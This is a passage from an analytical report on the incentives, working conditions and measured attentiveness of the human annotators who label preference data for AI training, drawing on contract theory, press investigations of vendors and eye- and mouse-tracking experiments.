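Liu and colleagues show that if annotators did not mind risk, linear pay would reach the ideal case however few items the developer checked, because the annotator would care only about her average pay. In the example, one repeated pair would be enough. But at $6 a point, a single mismatch would take her score from 100 to zero and leave her owing the developer $127 for a week's work. Nobody offers annotators such terms. Once pay has a floor, the developer needs enough checks to keep bad luck from pushing the annotator's pay below it.

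The models also assume a single contract, in which the annotator chooses her level of care once, the developer checks and pays, and the relationship ends. Frick and colleagues extend their result to an agent who adjusts her behaviour occasionally, as long as the adjustments are rare compared with the number of signals. Neither model includes the prospect of further work, which may matter more to an annotator than the current bonus. Liu and colleagues also assume that the developer knows the annotator's preferences and cost of effort well enough to predict her response to any offer, whereas a real developer would have to find the right bonus by trial and error.

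They also fix the number of labels the labeller produces. In practice, she can produce more by reading less, and payment systems often reward her for it.

### Rewarding speed draws effort from care

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study jobs that have several parts, some easier to measure than others. One example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, the worker has limited attention to divide, so paying more for one part of the job makes her spend less on the others.

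For preference labels, the developer can count the labels exactly but cannot see the care behind them. When the measured part of a job is counted without error, their formula for the best rate of pay per unit reduces to

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ is the value to the developer of one more label, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of care. The fraction, calculated from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of care she gives up for each extra label. If a further label is worth $1.00 to the developer but takes away 60 cents' worth of care elsewhere, the right piece rate is 40 cents. If it takes away $1.20 worth, the formula gives a negative rate. The developer should then pay nothing per label, since a worker penalised for each label could produce fewer.

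Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best even if the worker does not mind risk. They assume that the unmeasured part of the job is essential, that attention is interchangeable between the parts, and that people willingly do some work without extra pay. Any reward for the measured part then draws all of the worker's attention to it. With a fixed wage, she doesn't mind how she divides the work she does willingly, so she may as well divide it as the employer asks.

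This argument assumes that labellers will do some careful work without being rewarded for it. That seems reasonable for a lawyer who finds the questions interesting, but less so for someone comparing her four-hundredth pair of holiday itineraries. If she would do nothing carefully without such a reward, a fixed wage won't buy careful labels, and the developer has to go back to rewarding whatever it can measure.

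Another way to encourage care is to make the alternatives less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that an employer that can't measure a worker's performance can forbid her to do other things on company time instead of using incentive pay. They predict that people who work from home will depend more on performance pay, because an employer can't easily restrict what they do there. By this reasoning, neither method suits remote annotators well, since employers can't restrict them much and their performance is also hard to measure. Software that records clicks and screens is an attempt to impose some of the office's restrictions at home.

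Job design can also help. The model implies that easily measured tasks should go in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. A vendor could pay some people per item to check whether responses keep to a word limit, and pay others a flat hourly rate to judge which of two sympathetic letters is kinder. Someone paid per item for both tasks will judge the letters less carefully.

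### Piece rates, time caps and removal

Suppose a vendor pays $1.60 a pair and careful reading takes four minutes. A careful annotator earns $24 an hour, while one who skims each pair in a minute earns $96. To remove the financial advantage of skimming, the expected loss from being caught would have to be $72 for every hour spent skimming. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that firms which use them often inspect quality closely.

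Hourly pay removes this reward for speed, but it pays for time on the clock, and an annotator can leave a pair on the screen while she does something else. A vendor can limit its losses by capping the paid minutes for each pair. At $24 an hour with a three-minute cap, an annotator earns the full hourly rate on a pair that takes two minutes to read, but only $1.20, or $12 an hour, on a pair that takes six. The cap acts like a piece rate on long pairs, where she has the most reading to skip. An annotator who reads nothing can still wait out the three minutes and collect the full rate.

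Many jobs pay a flat wage and dismiss people whose work is poor enough. Frick and colleagues count this as another contract with two levels of pay, the higher of which includes the prospect of keeping the job. The threat of dismissal is stronger when the job is much better than the worker's best alternative and will last longer. If an annotator earns $100 a week more on this project than she could elsewhere, removal after the first week of a six-week project costs her $500, and removal after the fifth costs her $100. In the last week, the threat gives her no reason to take care unless the vendor has more work to offer.

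Removing annotators who fail a weekly check also causes wrongful removals to accumulate. If a careful annotator has a 5 percent chance of failing each week by bad luck, about one in four careful annotators will have failed at least once by the end of six weeks. A lenient pass mark keeps more of them, which supports the advice of Frick and colleagues, but it also lets annotators take less care. A vendor can avoid some wrongful removals by combining scores from several weeks before deciding whom to remove.

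### The vendor as a second agent

The effort a vendor puts into inspecting labels is also hidden from the developer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that if the developer pays only for volume and punctuality, the vendor's staff will put less effort into inspection. The vendor is also likely to impose the same terms on its annotators, because slow annotators make it miss its deadline.

But the developer can check the vendor's workforce as a whole more easily than any one annotator. In an earlier example, it took about 2,800 expert checks to tell a careful annotator from one who flips a coin on every fifth pair. If 200 annotators each produce 1,000 labels a week, 2,800 checks spread across all of them would measure their average care about as precisely as the same number would measure one annotator's. That is 1.4 percent of the week's labels, which a developer could manage. It could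 then pay the vendor according to the average and leave the vendor to find the careless individuals.

A large vendor should also tolerate variation in its pay better than an annotator who has rent to pay. Linear pay is close to ideal when the agent has little aversion to risk, so a price per label that rises with the audit score suits the contract between developer and vendor. The vendor can decide which annotators to keep using information the developer usually lacks, such as activity logs and annotators' records on previous projects.

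A vendor can improve the score without improving the labels. If it learns that the developer's expert prefers long answers, it can coach its annotators to prefer them too. Holmstrom and Milgrom report a comparable case from 1989, when a South Carolina teacher gave her classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A developer can reduce the problem by changing its reviewers and keeping their individual judgements from the vendor, but withholding those judgements also makes it harder for the vendor to learn from its mistakes.

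Holmstrom and Milgrom also predict that firms will employ people directly, with weak incentives, when important parts of the work are hard to measure. They cite studies of electronics companies, which tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents when it was hard to measure what each salesperson had sold. By the same reasoning, a developer might buy labels for clear pairs from a vendor and have salaried employees judge the close ones. The theory leaves out the cost of hiring several hundred people for a six-week project, and avoiding that cost is a large part of why developers pay vendors.

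### Scoring annotators against each other

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005, is another way to pay for care without an expert. The buyer pays a person according to how well her report predicts someone else's report about the same item. If the others are honest, she does best by being honest too. To set the payments, the buyer has to know in advance how people's opinions are related.

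Paying annotators simply for agreeing would reward two who always click on the first response, because they would agree every time. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a correction that takes the rate at which two annotators agree on the items they share and subtracts the rate at which their labels match on unrelated items. Two people who always click on the first response match 100 percent of the time on both, and two who flip coins match half the time on both, so each pair scores zero.

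Suppose careful annotators agree on 75 percent of the pairs they share, and the better response is equally likely to appear first or second. On unrelated pairs their labels match half the time by chance, so their score is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Suppose two other annotators both choose the longer response without reading. They agree on every shared pair. If the longer response appears first half the time, their labels on unrelated pairs also match half the time, so their score is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, twice that of the careful annotators.

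Whether this ruins the scheme depends on how many annotators take the shortcut of always picking the longer response. If careful annotators prefer the longer response 60 percent of the time, an annotator who always picks it scores 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 when matched with a careful one. The shortcut therefore scores less than reading the responses when nearly everyone is careful. Once more than about 27 percent of annotators use it, it scores more, even before counting the effort it saves. From there, every annotator who switches makes switching more attractive to the rest. Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction does not prevent this, because it works only if careless labels carry no information about the pair, and labels based on length do carry some.

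This is an instance of the objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Later schemes that try to meet it need the buyer to know something about who is diligent or what the shortcut is. If the developer can name the shortcut, such as choosing the longer response, it can take the unrelated pairs only from those in which the longer response appears in the same position. Two annotators who always choose the longer response then match on all of these as well, so their score falls to zero. Two careful annotators still score 0.75 − 0.52 = 0.23. The developer would have to repeat this for every shortcut it can think of, and annotators may find others.

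Peer scoring also penalizes honest annotators with unusual tastes. An attentive annotator who prefers blunt answers in a workforce that prefers gentle ones will score badly, and if her pay depends on the score, she has a reason to guess what the others will choose. The developer would then lose some of the real disagreement it is paying to record.

### Experiments on pay in online work

Experiments on online piecework support the distinction between paying more and paying for quality. In a study published in 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied the pay for tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. Mason and Watts attribute this to people who were paid more also thinking their work was worth more, and so feeling no better rewarded. But people paid for meeting a quota did better work for less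 money than people paid by the piece.

In 2015 Chien-Ju Ho, Aleksandrs Slivkins, Siddharth Suri and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan reported randomised experiments on the same marketplace with bonuses for good work. The bonuses improved quality on some tasks but not on others. They worked when they were large enough to notice and when more effort could produce a better result. The exact quality level required for the bonus mattered little, so a buyer has some room for error in setting it.

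The researchers also found signs that workers treat flat pay as partly dependent on performance, because they expect buyers to reject very poor work. A developer that adds a bonus may therefore gain less than the models predict, since its annotators already make some effort to avoid rejection.

Neither group tested preference labels, and their condition about effort is hard to meet with such labels. Reading more carefully helps an annotator find the response that ignores the question or gets the law wrong. When two responses are close in quality, ten minutes of thought may leave her as evenly divided as she was after one. A bonus tied to agreement with an expert would then pay her mostly for luck. These experiments therefore give a developer more reason to expect bonuses to improve labels on clear pairs than on close ones.

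## Reports and documents from labelling projects

In theory, annotators have reasons to take less care, but only evidence from real projects can show whether they do. Most of that evidence comes from journalists and labour groups, who have obtained vendors' internal documents or interviewed workers bound by confidentiality agreements. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented people, and projects that go well rarely make the news. These accounts can therefore show that something happened, and often why, but not how common it is.

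### Spam at Scale AI

Scale AI is a large vendor that worked for Google until Meta bought 49 percent of it in 2025. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal Scale documents that Inc. magazine obtained about Bulba Experts, a programme in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI systems. According to the documents, contributors submitted large amounts of spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning generated with GPT.

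Former contractors told Inc. that Scale often paid for this work because it had too few people to track the spammers down. Some of those it caught came back by using a VPN, which disguises a computer's location. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for, and that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to a single team.

A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed safeguards that removed spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be largely true. The memos describe spam that somebody noticed, and Scale may well have removed it, while the former contractors were talking about spam that got through. The documents can't show how much of it there was, and neither side has given a figure for the share of submissions that were worthless.

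Most of the spam described in these documents was also written work, where gibberish is obvious. A choice clicked without reading looks like any other, so safeguards that worked well against bad writing may still have missed careless comparisons.

Some controls were crude. Memos called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, which would have excluded careful workers along with spammers. Scale also kept records on individuals. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider reviewed 85 Scale documents that anyone with the link could open, some of which marked contractors as "high quality" or as suspected of cheating.

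Such records help only if the vendor knows who is doing the work. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, some owners of American and European accounts hire a person in another country to do the tasks and split the wage with them. The owner can pass the entry test and then hand over the account. A vendor's score for that account could combine the work of two people, and removing the account would not stop the second person from renting another.

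### Contractors who used AI on OpenAI's projects

OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, among other material, and rate and criticise the model's replies. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors from several of these projects. Some of the projects involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three contractors said that others had lost their jobs for using AI. One interviewee admitted using AI and provided what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

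The documents include instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work. These reviewers may not use AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, AI-like punctuation and very fast completion, and judge the overall pattern. At Scale, by contrast, managers had advised supervisors to check submissions with a detector called ZeroGPT.

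Most of these clues are in a contractor's writing. An annotator who pastes two responses into a chatbot and copies its choice gives the developer a model's opinion instead of the human one it is paying for. She leaves no prose to examine unless the project also asks for a written reason. Without one, the reviewer can check only the annotator's speed, which she can disguise by waiting before she clicks. Her labels would probably look respectable too, because a chatbot's choices are far from random.

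Reviewers also may not tell contractors why they suspect them, since that would help people hide their AI use. As a result, honest workers can't rebut an accusation because they don't know its grounds. If reviewers wrongly suspected one in a hundred honest contractors on a project of 10,000, about 100 people could lose their work because their writing resembles a chatbot's.

Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models. It said it invests heavily in detection and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. The documents and Mercor's statement are good evidence that some contractors use language models for their tasks, but much weaker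 evidence of how many do. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but that could be a small share of the group. A colleague might describe 100 people out of 5,000 as "tons", though they would be only 2 percent.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention to the results and chose one at random, or deliberately chose the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating results.

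Deliberately choosing the worse response does more damage than choosing at random. Suppose careful people prefer one response to another by 90 to 10, and one label in 50 comes from this contractor. Random choices would lower the better response's share of the labels from 90 percent to 89.2 percent, while deliberately wrong ones would lower it to 88.2 percent. Sabotage also takes some effort, because a person has to read the responses to know which is worse.

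A repeat check would miss a consistent saboteur, just as it misses someone who always picks the longer response, but an expert check would find the saboteur quickly. In the earlier example, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 65 percent of the time. A saboteur who always picked the response that careful people like less would agree 35 percent of the time, and about 28 checked labels would be enough to tell the two apart.

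### How many crowd workers use AI

Researchers have measured the use of language models among people who do short online tasks, though not among vendors' preference labellers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) gave the same five-minute survey to 50 people on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. All lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98 percent. The researchers' detection rules flagged 8 percent of the Prolific participants and 83.7 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants for using a language model.

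The gap is too large to be explained by small samples. A standard calculation that treats the participants as independent puts the share flagged at roughly 3 to 19 percent on Prolific and 71 to 91 percent on Mechanical Turk. But 40.8 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. If so, the range for Mechanical Turk should be wider. Vendors have reason to be wary of approval rates, because a filter that requires a record of accepted work admitted all 41 of the people flagged on Mechanical Turk.

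Self-reports give a higher figure for Prolific. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites research in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. The two figures are compatible, since a person may use a chatbot for some surveys but not for the one researchers inspect. Detection rules can also miss people who edit the chatbot's text.

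In a 2023 study, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts and estimated, from keystrokes and a text classifier, that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. In a later experiment, also on summaries, they estimated that about 30 percent used one when nobody had asked them not to. Asking workers to refrain and making it harder to copy and paste cut that share by about half, but summaries from workers who had been asked to refrain contained fewer of the essential keywords.

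These rates may not apply to preference labelling. A chatbot can write a summary in seconds that would take a worker several minutes, so the temptation to use one is strong. An annotator can save time on a comparison by just clicking an option, but the temptation returns if the project requires a written reason. The workers on these platforms also were not using a vendor's monitoring software or risking a steady income. The large difference between two platforms with the same entry requirements suggests that a developer should measure AI use in its own workforce rather than rely on another workforce's rate.

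### Time limits for Google's raters

Other reports describe workers who wanted more time. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported on contractors at Appen and Accenture who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Some earned as little as $14 an hour and worked very quickly, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Documents that Bloomberg saw set deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer.

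In September 2025, The Guardian reported similar pressure at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned vendor whose raters assess answers from Google's AI. One rater said the time limit for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. The task was to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Reading two such responses takes around four minutes, so the shorter limit cuts the time for fact-checking from about 26 minutes to 11.

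Some of GlobalLogic's workers also gave evidence for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. One, who worked through a subcontractor, described fact-checking all day with five minutes for each task. Another recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of all rating projects for Google told workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the project. In that case the pressure came from competition between vendors, and Google may not have known what it was getting for the lower price.

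The report also describes a change in Google's rules. Google had encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. An attentive rater who follows the new rule can approve an answer with a dangerous error in a part she doesn't understand.

According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google told the Guardian that raters provide external feedback that helps it measure how well its systems work, but that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hasty ratings would have distorted Google's measurements of its models without entering the training data. That could still affect the product, for instance if Google used the measurements to decide which version to release. Google's statement to the Guardian fits somewhat awkwardly with an earlier one. Fortune (2023)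 reported Google as saying that it was not relying only on the raters to improve the AI, which suggests that it was relying on them to some extent.

WIRED reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contractors on these projects had lost their jobs. It also saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using human ratings to train a system to rate responses automatically. Such a system would be another indirect way for hasty ratings to affect a finished model. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation (2025), which quoted an estimate that Google may use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. A few dozen interviews can't show whether five-minute limits were typical in a workforce that large.

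### A survey of American data workers

To get beyond individual testimony, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. The respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

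The respondents were not a random sample. Workers in touch with a union are probably more dissatisfied than others, and workers who lost their contracts may have been more eager to answer. The respondents also included content moderators and writers as well as people who rate AI responses. One interviewee, Kirn Gill, does work that closely resembles preference labelling. He sees the results of two versions of Google's search algorithm side by side and ranks them. Some of the report's percentages are inconsistent. For example, it lists independent contractors as 23 percent of respondents in one place and 19 percent in another, so small differences between its figures mean little.

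AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 69 percent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of those workers said this time was often too short to do the task accurately, which is at least 56 of the 160 workers if everyone answered both questions. More than 60 percent escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33 percent did so frequently every week.

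Skipping a task is the honest response to an impossible time limit, but it can still lower the quality of the data. Careful workers are most likely to skip the longest and hardest tasks, which then go to whoever is willing to rush them. Skipping also costs the worker money if no other task is available. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time.

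The problem gets worse when workers are paid only for the estimated time. A Telus worker described being paid for five minutes to check a video that might last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes would in effect work for half the hourly rate. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale, described projects with a one-hour maximum, after which the task expired and the worker received nothing. Under that rule, someone who needs 65 minutes to do a task well earns more by submitting a poor answer at 59 minutes.

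Half the respondents found the standards for remaining in good standing somewhat unclear, 36 percent found them very unclear and 14 percent found them completely clear. The contract models assume that annotators know these terms. An annotator who doesn't know them can't tell whether another minute of reading improves her position. It helps the vendor that she also can't aim just above the pass mark, but she may respond by doing more of the one thing she knows the vendor counts, usually finished tasks.

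Several workers blamed the checking itself. A business specialist who used to work for Outlier had a response marked down by a reviewer who was not a specialist. Managers did not always look into appeals properly and advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks. A GlobalLogic worker said raters had to reach 97 percent accuracy using guidelines that did not cover many of the responses they saw. An AI fact-checker in Florida guessed that three quarters of poor or unusable work was due to bad instructions. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that more effort or time would not remove some errors, since annotators who read everything will still disagree if the instructions are unclear.

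### Monitoring software and unpaid overruns

Vendors can try to observe effort directly by recording what happens on a worker's computer. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an article for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 data workers for various companies, reports that Mercor has its contractors install a program called Insightful, which tracks their time to the second. Time the program classifies as unproductive may be deducted from their pay, and if they don't type for a few minutes, it prompts them to say whether they have been working.

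Most of Dzieza's interviewees wrote prompts, model answers or grading criteria, jobs in which typing is a reasonable sign of activity. Typing is a poor sign in preference labelling, because an annotator reading two long responses carefully may not touch the keyboard for five minutes, while one who clicks at random every 20 seconds looks busy. If a vendor used the same settings for comparisons, the software would interrupt the careful annotator but not the one clicking at random.

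The software can also mislead the vendor about how long tasks take, because contractors under time pressure switch it off. A contractor whom Dzieza calls Chris saw colleagues say in the chat that they had exceeded the target time on a difficult task, and the next day they were gone. He began to switch Insightful off while he read the instructions, and he stopped the clock at the target time and kept working for free. Another contractor, a retail expert, had to invent requests that AI models would fail to handle. When her target fell from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half, she switched the software off and asked chatbots for help, then had one rewrite the result to sound more human.

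The log would show that both workers met the target, even though the first gave the client more care than it paid for and the second gave less. Hidden overruns also make the target look achievable, so a vendor that relies on the log may cut the target again. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which meeting a target leads the employer to set a harder one.

Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that the work is project-based and can be extended, paused or ended at any time as clients' needs change. She said that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Her statement addresses the insecurity of the work but doesn't explain the falling time targets, which nearly all the workers Dzieza spoke to had experienced.

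bianet tells a similar story about a freelance communications expert it calls Victoria, who worked through a vendor for a leading AI developer in 2026. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task and workers received no pay for tasks that ran over it. The number of people on the project tripled, and tasks disappeared within seconds of being posted. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. By then she had little to fear from being removed for careless work.

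Monitoring also creates legal risks for vendors. In April 2026, Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and invasive screen monitoring, according to bianet. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that workers sued Mercor the same month over the collection and exposure of their personal data. The suits followed a security breach that exposed recorded interviews and screenshots of workers' computers. The settlement doesn't establish that the claims against Scale were true, but a vendor deciding whether to record screens now has to consider the risk of lawsuits and leaks.

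### Telling imposed haste from chosen carelessness

The contractor who picked answers at random chose to be careless, but the rater with five minutes for a long fact-check had little choice. Their labels can look alike. Some cases lie between the two, such as that of the retail expert, who broke the rules by using a chatbot after her time had fallen by more than half.

A time limit can also make a developer's standard impossible to meet. Suppose a careful comparison takes eight minutes, a careless one takes one minute, and the vendor requires an average of five. An annotator who meets that average can compare at most four in every seven pairs carefully, since four careful comparisons and three careless ones take 35 minutes. Her commitment rate is then at most 57 percent, even if she is doing her best. A developer that penalises anyone below 80 percent would fail every annotator who obeys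 the limit, including any replacements.

A bonus helps only if it pays for the extra time a careful comparison takes. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, an annotator paid for five minutes per comparison earns $1.25. If she takes eight minutes over each one, her pay falls to about $9.40 an hour. To restore her wage, the developer would have to add 75 cents per careful comparison, and it would be simpler to pay for eight minutes. If the task expires at five minutes, the bonus won't help because she can't take the extra time.

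The time limit sometimes originates with the developer. People across the industry told Dzieza that a developer will try a batch of data on its model and then order a slightly different kind. The new instructions make each task take longer than the vendor estimated when it set its price, so the vendor cuts pay or tells workers to go faster. The developer gets the revised task at nearly the old price and may later blame the annotators for poor labels, without knowing that its new instructions left them short of time.

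A developer could find out which problem it has by varying the time limit. It could give a randomly chosen half of its annotators ten minutes for each pair and the other half five, with the same pay per hour and no penalty for using the full time. If the ten-minute group's labels agree better with expert judgments on clear pairs, the shorter limit was lowering label quality. If both groups do equally badly and the ten-minute group finishes early, more time would not help, and the developer should look at incentives, skill or the instructions.

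## Experiments on whether annotators read and notice

A vendor's activity log can't show whether an annotator read the responses, so researchers have tried to check by tracking what people look at and by secretly changing what is on the screen to see whether they notice.

### Swapping the annotator's choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) borrowed the choice-blindness method from psychology, in which the experimenter secretly replaces what a person has just chosen. When Petter Johansson and colleagues first tried it in 2005, with photographs of faces, people noticed only 13 percent of the swaps as they happened.

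Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, each of whom compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset. On ten of the 20 trials, the next page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. In six of these ten trials, it was the response the participant had chosen, and in the other four it was the one they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and did not show the other response.

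Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91 percent of the swaps went undetected (95 percent interval 86.2 to 94.2). This interval is somewhat too narrow because it assumes the trials were independent, when each person supplied four of them and 11 people made all 18 objections.

AI raters classified the written reasons. Two first looked for objections and agreed on every case. A reason counted as an objection only if the participant said that the response was not the one she had picked, so a complaint about its quality alone did not count. Four raters then sorted all 200 reasons by which response each one drew on, without knowing which ones the first two had marked as objections. Wu describes a manual check that changed three classifications and an audit by three more AI raters that changed another 13.

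| What the reason contained | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the response the participant really chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the substituted response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a response explaining that the planet Venus appears as a bright morning star and came to be associated with the Devil. The response substituted for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised the substitute as specific and accurate.

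### What a missed swap can show

The written reasons suggest that more than one annotator in ten reads the responses. In 87 of the 200 trials, the participant either objected or described the response she had chosen, so she had probably read at least part of it. The 42 reasons based on the substituted response could have come from people who had clicked at random, or from people who had read both responses and found little difference between them. The reasons that gave only general praise don't show whether the participant had read the responses.

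Another nine participants noticed a swap but said nothing until a questionnaire at the end, where they described the manipulation. A crowd worker who thinks the website has made a mistake may prefer to keep quiet, since the buyer decides whether to accept her work.

Wu argues that unspoken suspicion makes no practical difference, because labelling platforms record only the label. But on a real project nobody replaces the annotator's choice after she clicks, so a missed swap would not put a wrong label into the data. The experiment shows that people often fail to defend a choice they have just made, but not that they made it carelessly. The preference may have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time. This is also one small, single-author study, and Wu acknowledges that professional interfaces often keep both responses on screen,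 which would make a swap much easier to spot.

The experiment is more informative about written reasons, which some projects collect partly as a check on the annotator. Wu reports, without test statistics, that the reasons people gave after missing a swap matched genuine ones in length and timing. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a fluent, specific reason explains the annotator's choice.

### Recording what people read

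In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked the reading itself by blurring all the text on the screen, so that participants had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. They recruited 300 people on Prolific, who each judged ten pairs of responses. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, which came from the same Anthropic dataset.

Participants read 55 percent of the words in the responses and 59 percent of those in the prompts, if a word counts as read when the cursor rests on it for at least 160 milliseconds. These figures are less worrying than they look, because attentive readers pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the". Participants read less than a tenth of the text in only 1.9 percent of trials, and some of those may have been accidental clicks. But a tutorial had just told them to read carefully, and the blurred text was a constant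 reminder that the software was tracking their reading. The share of trials in which annotators barely read the text could be much higher on an ordinary project.

Participants tended not to read responses to the end, especially the ones they rejected. This saves time when a response is bad from the first line, but it is riskier with a question like the tenant's about withholding rent. The better answer might not mention written notice until its last sentence, and an annotator who stopped halfway would reject it without seeing its main advantage.

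De Langis and colleagues found that annotators who agreed about a pair had read about as much of the text as those who disagreed (58 and 57 percent). They take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. But agreement is a weak test of quality, because two annotators who both stop reading before a crucial sentence may agree on the worse answer.

Reading time was not a reliable sign of care. People who disagreed spent 338 milliseconds on each word, compared with 315 for people who agreed. They also moved between the prompt and the responses slightly more often, by about 0.14 standard deviations. The most likely explanation is that people read more slowly and disagree more often when the two responses are close in quality. A vendor that treated slow work as careful would partly be rewarding annotators for being given difficult pairs.

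People went back to reread something in 54 percent of trials. Those who agreed did this more often, while those who disagreed more often moved back and forth between the two responses. These are correlations, so they don't show that telling annotators to reread would improve their labels.

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory eye tracker, which doesn't require blurred text. The 24 participants all had at least a master's degree and judged responses that averaged only 58 words, but their eyes still did not rest on about 51 percent of the words. The two instruments measure slightly different things. Remote crowd workers nevertheless seem to have covered about as much of the text as the laboratory participants, so a developer that treated half-read text as proof of carelessness would judge nearly all annotators careless.

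Eye tracking also showed that people spent longer on each word of the rejected response, with an effect size of 0.20 standard deviations. If the differences follow a normal distribution, people spent longer per word on the rejected response in about 58 pairs out of 100. "Rejected" refers to the dataset's original labels rather than the participants' own choices, and this mismatch may have weakened the relationship.

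### Workers who barely looked

Measurements on Amazon Mechanical Turk are less reassuring. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked workers' eyes through their webcams, with their consent. Eighty-three workers questioned chatbots about topics they picked, then rated single responses or chose between two. The researchers at first admitted only workers with the site's "master" status, and later also those with an acceptance rate of 97 percent and at least 10,000 approved tasks.

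Despite these requirements, 39 of the 83 workers fell below the researchers' thresholds for how long they looked at the responses or how much of the text they viewed. Poor webcams could explain some of these results. The researchers then read the workers' written summaries of their conversations and removed 24 people whose summaries were weak or non-committal. Those 24 had done only 9.4 percent of the tasks, so the share of bad data was much smaller than the share of bad workers.

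Chang and colleagues also tried to predict which response a worker would choose. Models given only the text were right about 55 percent of the time, while one that also used eye and mouse movements reached 64 percent. The 64 percent is probably a little too high, because the researchers selected the most useful measurements using all their data, including the test data. Mouse movements contributed more than gaze, apparently because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long response. A vendor could therefore get most of the benefit without filming its annotators, although even 64 percent is far too low to show whether any one choice was careful.

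For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowd workers' judgments of summaries. They screened the workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check. The check was meant to be simple and visible, but only 24 percent of workers passed it. The researchers concluded that crowd workers are not suitable for subjective judgments of long texts, and stopped using them.

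Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found the opposite in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They sometimes showed annotators a response that a model had written for a different prompt, next to one written for the prompt shown. Annotators rated the misplaced response lower over 97 percent of the time. But a reply to the wrong question is obvious from its first line, so an annotator can pass this test with very little reading.

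### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues' annotators noticed misplaced responses but often missed factual errors. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make several language models write cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers marked the errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves for each type of error.

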